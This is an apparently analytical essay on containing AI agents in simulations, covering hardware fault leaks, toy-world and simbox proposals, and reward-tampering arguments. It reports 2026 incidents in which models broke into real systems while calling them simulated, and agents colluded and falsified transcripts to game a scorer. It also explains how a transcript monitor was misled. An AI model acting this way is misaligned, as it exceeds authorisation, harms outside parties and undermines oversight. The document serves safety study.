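Google has reported similar errors. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expects silent corruption every week or two in a run of that size. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that, during the training of a later model, Google's system repeated any step that looked suspicious. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error, which is about one in every 6,700 training steps.

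ECC does not solve this, because the error may arise in the processor's logic rather than in memory. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in the logic of a data-centre GPU whose memory had ECC, and still found about 25,000 cases of silent corruption. Davidad's list of conditions should therefore include a check on the calculations themselves.

Determinism makes such a check possible, since any difference between two runs must then come from a fault. But a chip with a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer twice, so the second run should use another chip. Running everything twice doubles the computation. Google's method needs less because it repeats only steps that look wrong, but it would miss a small error that helped an agent without disturbing the overall figures. A blockchain protects better, because many computers repeat every calculation and one faulty machine cannot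 change the agreed result.

### Are the errors random?

Davidad's second argument is that the few bits an agent might get from memory errors are "about as random as they come". The claim of zero probability depends on the same assumption.

Sridharan and colleagues compared memory faults in Cielo, a supercomputer at more than 7,000 feet, where cosmic rays are stronger, with those in a supercomputer at 43 feet. One manufacturer's memory chips had nearly three times as many faults at the higher site, though another's had slightly fewer. An agent that could count its memory faults would therefore have weak evidence of its altitude.

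Errors also cluster on particular machines. In *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System*, Ferreira, Levy and colleagues recorded 4.4 million corrected memory errors on a computer with 2,592 nodes, and eight nodes produced more than half of them. They found no strong link between errors and temperature, although engineers often expect one.

Silent corruption may depend on the work a chip is doing. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 15 faulty servers, which a cloud company had withdrawn from use, with a healthy one running the same deterministic training, so any difference between the two had to be a hardware error. The errors came in bursts separated by long stretches with none. On two servers they peaked in the first few steps, which the researchers attribute to the heavier load at the start. *LLM-PRISM* likewise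 warns that intense training can expose defects that factory tests miss.

This matters because an agent's actions affect the workload. If some actions made errors more likely, the errors would carry information about those actions and about the machine. The No Free Lunch theorem would not apply, since it concerns a world where every possible set of data is equally likely, so the claim of zero probability is too strong. Davidad's bet about virology is still very safe, because a machine's tendency to fail under load gives no information about viruses.

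### Faults that the computation causes itself

Deliberate faults are a more serious challenge to the premise that the computer evaluates the function correctly. Rowhammer requires no clock, network or randomness, and attackers have already bypassed ECC on one type of GPU. Davidad is right that an algorithm can't do anything clever to get more information out of cosmic rays, but a fault that a program causes by its own memory use can recur, and it depends on what the program does.

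The commenter who had called the argument circular worried that an agent might use induced faults as a makeshift clock, which would make attacks like Spectre possible again. He did not claim that this would work, and an agent that can only steer a car or move a paddle still faces the same obstacles to causing such a fault.

An agent would first learn from an induced fault about the weak cells in one memory chip. Repeating the run on a second computer, with different weak cells, would expose the fault. Without such a comparison, determinism protects well against accidental leaks but much less well against a program designed to break the hardware.

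### How many trials a weak leak requires

A leak can exist and still be too weak to learn. Suppose it makes one action succeed slightly more often than another, with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. A statistician who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, needs about

*n* = 7.85 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

trials of each action. Telling 51% from 50% takes about 39,000 trials per action, and telling 50.1% from 50% takes about 3.9 million. An advantage one-tenth as large needs a hundred times as many trials.

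These numbers are large for a person but not for a simulated agent, so a faint leak is not necessarily safe. The hide-and-seek agents played 380 million games before box surfing appeared. If they had tried each of two actions in half of those games, a difference of about 0.014 percentage points would have been detectable by the same formula. Thompson's search for a tone-detecting circuit ran about 250,000 tests, enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 percentage points.

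A learning agent doesn't carry out a significance test, but it needs a roughly comparable number of trials. Each success makes it slightly more likely to repeat what it just did, and a real advantage has to outweigh the effect of chance successes. The agent also isn't told which pattern to look for, but searching many patterns takes only a few times as many trials as testing one. A statistician who checks a thousand possible patterns, and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm among them, needs about 120,000 trials per action instead of 39,000.

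The formula assumes that the leak stays the same. In practice, the load on a computer changes from hour to hour, and a large training run spreads its games over many chips with different quirks. The agent also changes as it learns, and a single game contains many actions that could have caused the result. All of this increases the number of trials needed.

For hardware errors, the number of errors an agent experiences matters more than the number of games it plays. To learn that one action causes errors twice as often as another, it would need to experience about 70 errors in all. At the rate of silent corruption that Meta noticed, six in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, that would take about 21 months, even if every error visibly affected the agent. Changes to the batch, by contrast, altered the Llama model's result in 40% of Qin and colleagues' comparisons with vLLM's default settings, and the Gemma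 model's in 76%. If an agent ever learns to use nondeterminism, it is much more likely to start with ordinary effects of load like this one than with cosmic rays, and developers can remove these effects without giving up much.

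## Proposals to raise agents that know only a simulated world

Determinism keeps facts about the computer from reaching the agent. Two other proposals might help if some reached it anyway. Alex Mennen proposes giving an agent goals that concern only a simulated world, and Jacob Cannell proposes raising an agent without the idea that anything outside the simulation exists. Neither proposal is mainly about hardware leaks, but both depend on how an agent would interpret one.

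### Goals that end where the toy world ends

Mennen, on the forum LessWrong, imagines a small world that exists only as a mathematical definition, with physics much like ours. The definition includes an AI, running on idealised hardware, that tries to arrange the rest of that world in some desired way. People in the real world compute what happens and copy whatever is useful, such as the design of a bridge.

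Mennen argues that an AI in a mathematically defined toy world would have no reason to manipulate the people running it on a real computer, even though they could give it more computing power. Manipulating them would change only their copy of the toy world, not the mathematical object itself, just as pressuring a calculator's owner doesn't change the value of 7 × 8. The mathematical world has no spectators, so trying to manipulate them there would be wasted effort. The AI therefore wouldn't try, and neither would an accurate simulation of it.

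The argument depends on the simulation being accurate, and a leak makes it inaccurate. Suppose the AI's actions flip a bit in the physical memory. The flip changes nothing in the mathematical world, so an AI that plans from that world's definition has no use for it. An agent that learns by trial and error, without ever seeing the definition, learns from the rewards that the physical computer returns. If the flip raises those rewards, training reinforces the actions that caused it. Mennen's proposal therefore suits a planner with a complete description of its world much better than it suits a learner.

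A related forum post, *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, would have the AI treat such failures as a signal to stop. The AI knows the rules of its world and considers two hypotheses. Under H1 the rules always hold, and under H2 random bits sometimes flip. It also has a button that ends the simulation. If *q* is the probability it gives to H2, its expected score is

*r*^*T* · [(1 − *q*) · *u* + *q* · 2],

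where *u*, between 0 and 1, measures success at its task, *T* is the time at which it presses the button, and *r* is slightly less than 1. An AI that is sure of H2 can only lose by waiting, so it presses at once. To people outside, H2 means that the real world is interfering with the program, although neither hypothesis mentions a computer.

If the evidence is unclear, the AI might wait too long to stop. Suppose finishing the task would raise *u* from 0 to 1, but the delay would reduce the score by 10%. Stopping now is worth 2*q* and finishing first is worth 0.9(1 + *q*), so the AI stops only if *q* is above 82%. According to the post, the formula probably needs improvement. A clear violation of the rules would make the AI stop, because H1 allows no exceptions, but only if the AI can't invent a third hypothesis. If it could add a rule of its own, it could explain a regular leak without any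 random flips and keep working.

Even in a perfect sandbox, the AI's answers can be dangerous. In the post's example, people ask for a cure for flu and get a virus that makes its hosts partly immune and kills them a few years later. The AI has no interest in the real world, and the harm comes from people who copy its solution. One of Mennen's critics similarly argued that in engineering, human designers respect many constraints they could not easily put into words, and that a virtual world would leave those out.

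### Growing up in a simbox

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes a way to test whether a design for an artificial mind produces altruistic agents. The test takes place in a simbox, short for simulation sandbox, a simulated world where agents of roughly human ability are born, learn, compete and usually die. Human judges watch the agents and can inspect their thoughts, but the verdicts never enter the simulation, so the agents can't learn to please the judges. In one possible ending, an agent that has won supreme power must choose between keeping it and giving up its life to bring all the others back to life.

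The worlds are deliberately primitive, with magic in place of technology. The agents have no words for computation or simulation, and their senses suit their own world's physics. Cannell thinks an agent raised in a cartoon world would find ours as hard to accept as we would a world with four dimensions of space. He also argues that a lack of knowledge limits a mind more than a lack of talent does. A genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might at best have become a Plato, who came only vaguely close to the idea of a simulated world.

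So he puts the risk of escape "near epsilon". He worries more about religion, because agents who expect a god to judge them may behave well for the sake of the afterlife, which would spoil the test. In a footnote he allows that a superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime of observations. He thinks somebody would notice, because he estimates that this would take about as much computing as all of human civilisation.

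A simbox would leak outside information to its agents by design. Memory is expensive, so many agents would share most of what they have learned, and copies of one agent might live in a hundred worlds at once. Each copy would then learn almost a hundred times faster than it could from its own experience alone. Cannell suggests that memories from the other copies could reach an agent as dreams. An agent without the concept of a simulation would presumably regard these dreams as a normal part of sleep, even though they carried real information from outside its world.

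### Could the agent work it out?

tailcalled (2015), in *Boxing an AI?*, had earlier proposed connecting an AI to a game without telling it that it was in one, on the grounds that nobody can escape from a prison they don't know exists. Commenters were doubtful. One pointed out that people worked out that fusion happens inside stars, which nobody has visited. Another thought the AI would notice that its computing power was limited. tailcalled asked why a limit should imply a box, but accepted that it would be some evidence, of a strength that depends on what one expects an unsimulated universe to be like.

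A third commenter suggested a concrete version, in which the AI runs inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, and nobody ever interacts with it. If the AI begins to need more computation, the whole grid slows down, including the AI, so the people outside have time to turn it off. Someone else asked what use such an AI would be, since its world has so little in common with ours. A simbox has a milder form of this problem, because making it more realistic makes it a better test of an agent but also lets the agent learn more about the world outside.

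Someone in a similar discussion suggested detecting a simulation with two facing mirrors, because graphics programs stop tracing light after a fixed number of reflections. That works for a person who knows how real mirrors behave, but an agent raised in the simulation would learn that light stops after, say, five reflections.

*What can go wrong with the following protocol for AI containment?* also relies on the inhabitants not knowing our physics, and adds an automatic check that nothing in the program breaks the laws of their world. Its author guesses that the inhabitants could learn about their software but not their hardware, and asks experts for corrections. The cache experiments provide one, because small networks learned to use the behaviour of real Intel processors, though those networks had far more direct access to memory than a villager in a simbox would.

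### Three learners and one leak

Suppose a regular leak does reach the agent, like the late pictures in the ball game. A model-free learner learns only a habit of releasing the button early. A learner with a world model learns a physical law that the air is thick. A third learner infers that a machine draws the pictures and sometimes draws them late. All three might catch the same number of balls in ordinary play.

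An agent built without a world model may still learn one. *General agents need world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its surroundings if it comes close enough to the best possible results on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals. A model-free agent that only catches balls may have nothing but habits. If it could also dodge balls, or catch them in any order it was told to, its behaviour would have to contain something equivalent to the law of thick air. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent would also infer the existence of a computer, because a law that predicts the lag correctly is accurate enough.

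### Why thick air usually beats a computer

A standard way to compare two explanations is to add the length of the hypothesis to the length of the data once the hypothesis has helped to compress them:

total length = *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*).

An explanation whose total length is *n* bits shorter gets 2^*n* times the weight. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect learner, uses a similar weighting for the programs that might be producing its experience.

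Suppose the law of thick air takes 40 bits to state, while describing a computer with a drawing program and a queue of work takes 1,000 bits, plus 5 to derive the lag from it. These numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact size. Both explanations predict the same pictures, so the data take the same number of bits to encode either way, and the total is 965 bits shorter with the law. Another million games of the same kind would not change this difference.

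Suppose other people's programs slow the computer, so that in half the games, apparently at random, the air is thick with only five balls. Recording whether the air is thick takes the agent one bit per game. If the agent supposes a computer whose users work office hours, and this predicts the thick air correctly 90% of the time, it needs only 0.47 bits per game. The saving of 0.53 bits per game would offset the extra 965 bits needed to describe the computer after about 1,800 games. But the agent could instead add a season to its law, with thick air during part of a long cycle. If the season takes 60 bits to describe and predicts equally well, the saving offsets those bits after about 113 games. The computer is then again the longer explanation, as it would be for almost any single regularity, because a short law could match it.

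A computer becomes the better explanation when it accounts for many regularities at once. If each separate law takes *c* bits, the computer takes *M* bits once, and deriving each effect from it takes *d*, the computer is shorter when the number of leaks is greater than

*M* / (*c* − *d*).

The numbers above give 29 leaks. Slow crowds, mirrors that show only five reflections and distant hills without detail seem unrelated unless one supposes that something is saving work.

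Even then, the agent could propose a simpler explanation, a law that only so much can happen in the world at any moment. This would resemble a conservation law and require nothing outside the world. It would be hard to defend only if the limit shrank although nothing in the world had changed. The best evidence for a computer would therefore be a pattern whose structure matches something outside the world, such as thick air that clears at weekends and on public holidays, or scraps of another program's data in a language that nobody in the agent's world speaks.

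The agent's prior knowledge can greatly change the result. A language model has read about computers, so it doesn't have to invent the idea of one to explain a leak. If referring to a known idea takes 50 bits instead of 1,000, two leaks are enough to justify that explanation. Cannell's ban on technology keeps *M* large. Familiarity with simulations can also mislead a model, and in 2026 some models mistook real systems for simulated ones.

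In a forum discussion of sandboxing an AI by simulating physics for it, one participant argued that there is a limit to how well ignorance of the real world can contain an agent. The agent's own code, the rules of its world and its running time are all clues. If the total data exceed the length of a full description of reality, something like AIXI would work out where it was. tailcalled made a similar comparison and thought it favoured the sandbox. The limit is too pessimistic as a forecast for real agents, because AIXI has unlimited computing power and considers every possible program. A real learner has to think of the right hypothesis before it can weigh it, and most of the data in a toy world are about the toy world.

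### Where does the reward come from?

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would run experiments to find out where its reward comes from, with disastrous results. Cohen and Hutter summarize the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

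Everything the agent has seen is consistent with two hypotheses, that the reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent then works to control what the camera sees and to protect the camera forever from asteroids and human interference.

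Cohen sets out six assumptions in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In brief:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally when uncertain, and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
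4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents in any contest that it can win.

The third assumption matters most for an agent in a simulated world, and Cohen himself thinks it fails for an agent that plays chess. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than one involving planet Earth and a computer that evaluates the game, so a rational agent would accept the first and ignore the second. It could hardly test the second anyway, because it could reach the people watching only through its moves.

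The same reasoning covers most agents in toy worlds. If each reward is at most 1, the most an agent can expect to gain from an experiment is the probability of the rival hypothesis times the number of rewards still to come. With odds of a billion to one against the rival and five rewards left, that limit is five billionths of a point. This example is close to one of Cohen's. With a gap of 965 bits, no realistic number of future rewards would make the experiment worthwhile.

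A leak can still defeat the designers' hypothesis even if the agent has no concept of a computer. In the mining game, where striking one rock happened to flip a bit in the score, "reward comes from ore" would predict the score badly and "this rock holds treasure" would predict it well. The agent would have taken control of its reward, as Cohen and colleagues fear, but it would understand what it was doing only in terms of its own world. It might guard the rock against other miners, but it would have no reason to guard the power supply.

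Critics doubt that trained agents pursue reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza might want pizza rather than reward. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free training that strengthens whatever actions came before a reward. Cohen's interviewer compared this training to breeding dogs by picking the best of ten in each litter, where none of the dogs needs to know what the breeder is selecting for.

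Cohen replied that an agent placed in one unfamiliar game after another must learn its goal from something it observes, such as the score, and can then tamper with that observation. He regards "it just wants to win at chess" as another way of saying that the agent has an enormous bias towards one hypothesis. Cohen's view seems right for agents that must work out new goals. Turner's account fits the habit-learner in the ball game better, since that agent never has to work out what earns points.

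A commenter replying to Turner argues in *I think fewer other people were making this mistake than you expect* that sufficiently intelligent agents will have the concept of reward because they know many facts about machine learning. A simbox would keep those facts from the agents inside it.

Cohen's own remedy is to seal a human operator in a room with the agent and design the agent to maximize only the rewards it receives before the door opens. Such an agent could know all about the outside world and still gain nothing from influencing it, provided that it couldn't pass information through the walls or tamper with whatever ends the session.

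### Telling the learners apart

An observer can change the computer and watch how the agent responds. The table lists the behaviour to expect in the ball game, assuming heavy load also blurs the distant hills.

| What the observer changes | Habit | Law of thick air | Computer behind the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster machine removes the lag | Still releases early, until missed balls retrain it | Adjusts after a few wrong predictions | Adjusts, and expects the hills to be sharp as well |
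| The agent now scores by dodging balls | Has to learn a new habit | Allows for the lag from the first game | Allows for the lag from the first game |
| Other users slow the machine at fixed hours | Learns only what pays in each condition | Adds weather or seasons | Looks for other signs of the same users |

Removing the leak distinguishes a habit from a model fairly well, as long as the observer also stops training. If training continues, the habit fades too, and only the speed of the change distinguishes the two. To tell whether the agent has inferred a law or a computer, the observer needs at least two leaks with a common cause. The observer changes the cause, lets the agent see one effect and checks whether it anticipates the other. An agent that has inferred a law limiting how much can happen at once would also pass this test, so the observer also needs a pattern that comes from outside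 the game, such as the office hours.

An observer can't tell from behaviour alone how an agent stores what it knows. *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* describes a procedure that improves a plan step by step without ever storing a current best model of the world. It should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first builds such a model, though with more computation. An agent that had inferred both a computer and an observer might also deliberately keep up an old habit. A negative result is therefore much stronger evidence about a small network than about a capable agent. With a capable agent, the observer would also want to examine the internal workings, as Cannell's judges can.

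### Does it matter what the agent thinks?

On one view, it doesn't matter whether the agent understands what it is doing. *AI Risk Demos* uses a planning program in a small grid world to show that nobody needs to ask whether an AI "wants" to do wrong, because the bad solutions are the predictable results of the most straightforward methods. The tic-tac-toe programs crashed even though the network that beat them had no notion of memory. A flipped bit corrupts a stranger's file just as badly if the agent was only mining for treasure. An engineer closing a leak needs to know what triggers it and can usually ignore the agent's beliefs.

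tailcalled and Cannell take the other view, that an agent with no concept of anything outside its world can't make plans about what is outside. This is persuasive about anything beyond the leak itself. An agent that explains the lag as a law of thick air won't look for a faster processor or appeal to the person who runs the game, and it can't foresee that an engineer will fix the lag. An agent that has inferred that a computer runs its world can investigate what else the computer does, and the leak is then a much smaller part of the danger.

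The claim that an ignorant agent can't conceal a leak is weaker. Ofria's digital organisms and the cache agents both came to evade detection without any idea that they were being watched, though only after many rounds in which they were penalized for being detected. An agent that had never been penalized this way and had no concept of an observer would have no reason to hide anything.

Cannell's rule that verdicts never re-enter the simulation should therefore protect against agents learning to hide what they do within a single run. It protects less across runs, because the judges' scores decide which designs go on to the next simbox. If engineers discard every design whose agents visibly exploit a leak, they will favour designs whose agents exploit it where the judges don't look.

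## The 2026 incidents in which models took real systems for simulated ones

Cannell wants agents that never suspect they live in a simulation. In 2026, AI models that had the concept of a simulation made roughly the opposite mistake by treating parts of the real internet as a simulation or an exercise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analyses four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September.

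All four happened in tests of hacking skill built by the same outside partner. In these "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret, the flag. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

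Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The review missed some runs that had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Four models on the open internet

Claude Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. It soon found credentials that gave it access to the real internet, and it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for threats. The model used credentials from one machine to enter the live database of the company that owned it. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

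An internal research model of about the same ability lost its target when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and tested whether it was real. The model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

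In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website without ever taking it for a simulation. The fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name as the real one, and the model attacked the real site when it couldn't find the flag. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise. The command for giving up didn't work because of another configuration mistake, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It eventually broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information. It described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, but never as simulated.

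So only two of the four models called their surroundings a simulation. The other two were wrong about which systems belonged to the exercise.

### How the models read the evidence

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed each result the model had received to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding transcript, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as coming from real systems. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest.

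Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". It then recognised that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated and carried on. When security scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

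The research model did run tests, and the results were more mixed. It found genuine security certificates, but a well-known public file was missing and some replies were implausibly fast. A separate copy of the model judged that 66% of this evidence pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model repeated the error, concluding 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

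Even a strong expectation of being in a simulation can't fully explain such conclusions. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of reality is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent signs multiply the odds in favour of reality by

4⁵ = 1,024,

which should leave the model undecided. Ten should make it about as sure of reality as it had been of the simulation.

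This arithmetic does not apply to a perfect replica, which would produce the same evidence as the real internet. But a perfect replica is unlikely to begin with, because hardly anyone would copy the whole internet for a hacking exercise.

Anthropic found no single root cause, but some of the models' expectation that they were in a simulation may have come from training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Such episodes became rarer as training went on, which suggests that training did not consistently reward the behaviour.

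### Why Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. It now attributes their behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

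Much of the evidence comes from replays. The researchers restarted a run from a chosen point, changed what the model saw or had just thought, and recorded what it did next.

| Model | Change in the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Added signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%) |
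| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the machine was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route; in 22% of replays, looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Research model, at the point where it had stopped | None | Stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays |
| Research model, at the same point | Inserted the thought that the company was real | Always stopped |
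| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Engaged with the real site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Engaged in 23%, almost always only to read |

The added signs that the internet was real did not make Mythos 5 stop more often, which suggests that it did not go ahead only because it thought the internet was simulated. Its tendency to continue what it had already started seems to have mattered more. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90% of replays when that was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

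There are also reasons to doubt that Mythos 5's stated belief was sincere. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged that it might be in up to 88% of answers around the time it chose its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no operator would read the answer (27%, compared with 13%). Tools that read the model's internal state showed signs of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic treats these signs as weak evidence because such tools can produce false explanations.

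Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the incidents. Each run involved a single copy of a model, which kept to its assigned task and didn't try to coordinate with others. Anthropic also tested a monitor, an AI system that reads transcripts afterwards to look for dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A monitor can therefore miss harm that a model isn't trying to hide, if it accepts the model's mistaken claim that its environment is simulated.

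So far, these findings come from Anthropic, which made the models. As of September, it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents.

### A boundary crossed without an escape

The incidents show that a capable agent can cross its sandbox's boundary without representing the act as an escape, even when it has the concept of escape. The clearest example is the research model, which had asked whether the internet was real and treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 is a weaker example because its belief may not have been sincere.

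These models knew enough to represent a leak as a fact about something outside their world, and not only as a habit or a law of that world. Yet the research model treated the real internet as part of the exercise, rather like the ball player that explains a slow computer as a change in the weather. Unlike the ball player, the research model had considered the right explanation and rejected it.

So an agent that knows about the outside world can still mistake a real system for a simulated one. Even recognising that a system is real may not stop an agent from entering it without permission. In 89% of its answers to a follow-up question, Opus 4.7 said that the company was real, but in 75% it said that it had permission to enter the system. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, the model always conceded that its actions were not authorised.

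A way to give up might have prevented some of the harm. In another replay, Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty. The model used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

The incidents provide no evidence that an agent could learn a hardware side channel as ordinary physics. The models got out through a network connection that somebody had left open, using what they already knew about the internet. This happened during testing rather than training, so the models did not learn the route gradually through reward.

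Anthropic's later tests can't show how newer models would behave on the real internet. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests.

### An agent that worked out where it was

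*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to find out where it was and how and why they had deployed it. They initially blocked all outside network access except an internal connection to language models.

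The agent identified AISI from names in network settings and certificates. A username in another setting led it to an employee's full name. It learned the cloud provider and hardware from ordinary system labels, and it reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research from a list of more than a thousand model names. It correctly inferred that it was in a sandbox for evaluations. The researchers tried to remove such clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

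These were inward leaks, but they required no measurement of timing or rounding errors. Someone trying to hide the machine's design from an agent could make every calculation give the same result on all chips and still leave the hardware's name in a system file. Removing every label may not help, because an agent can take an unusually empty environment as a sign of a test.

The difference from the Claude incidents may have more to do with the task than with ability. OpenClaw's task was to find out where it was, so a wrong answer would not have helped it. The Claude models could continue with their tasks only if the systems they had found were fair targets. But the agents and conditions also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of ability.

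### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's computers broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' reasoning and found that they mostly knew they were doing something outside their task (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

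OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to isolate them from one another. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to attack in the permitted way, and agents assigned to those targets began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

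Most of the agents were trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Like the model that looked for its grader in METR's GPU test, they had a representation of something outside the task that decided their score, but theirs was inaccurate. In it, the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. The actual scorer did not check transcripts. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct flags and could have got full marks by submitting them.

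One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but such restraint was rare. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Unlike the Claude models, these agents also tried to tamper with their transcripts. At least 20% showed an interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and only rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

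### The public record by route

According to OpenAI's technical report, the Hugging Face attack began when the agents got out of their sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability in a package repository, a server that supplies software to other programs.

Other publicly reported incidents involved networks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI reports that its models reached the public internet in two sets of tests run by outside organisations. AISI had allowed internet access in one set, but the testing company Irregular had meant to isolate the other. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, November 2026) describes an OpenAI research model that tried to reach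 the internet after its approved connection failed.

The closest hardware case is the OpenAI test in which isolated agents communicated through a shared processor, but Tom's Hardware reports that they had been asked to do so. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August case in which an agent was told to break out of a virtual machine. The agent tried hardware flaws, found them too unreliable and got out through software flaws instead.

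No publicly reported incident up to early December 2026 appears to involve an agent that used a hardware leak without being asked to. This is some evidence that capable agents usually find easier routes, but only weak evidence that no agent has used a leak this way. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and an agent using a hardware leak might have produced none. An agent that steers a simulated car doesn't write down its reasoning, so there would be no written reasoning to search.
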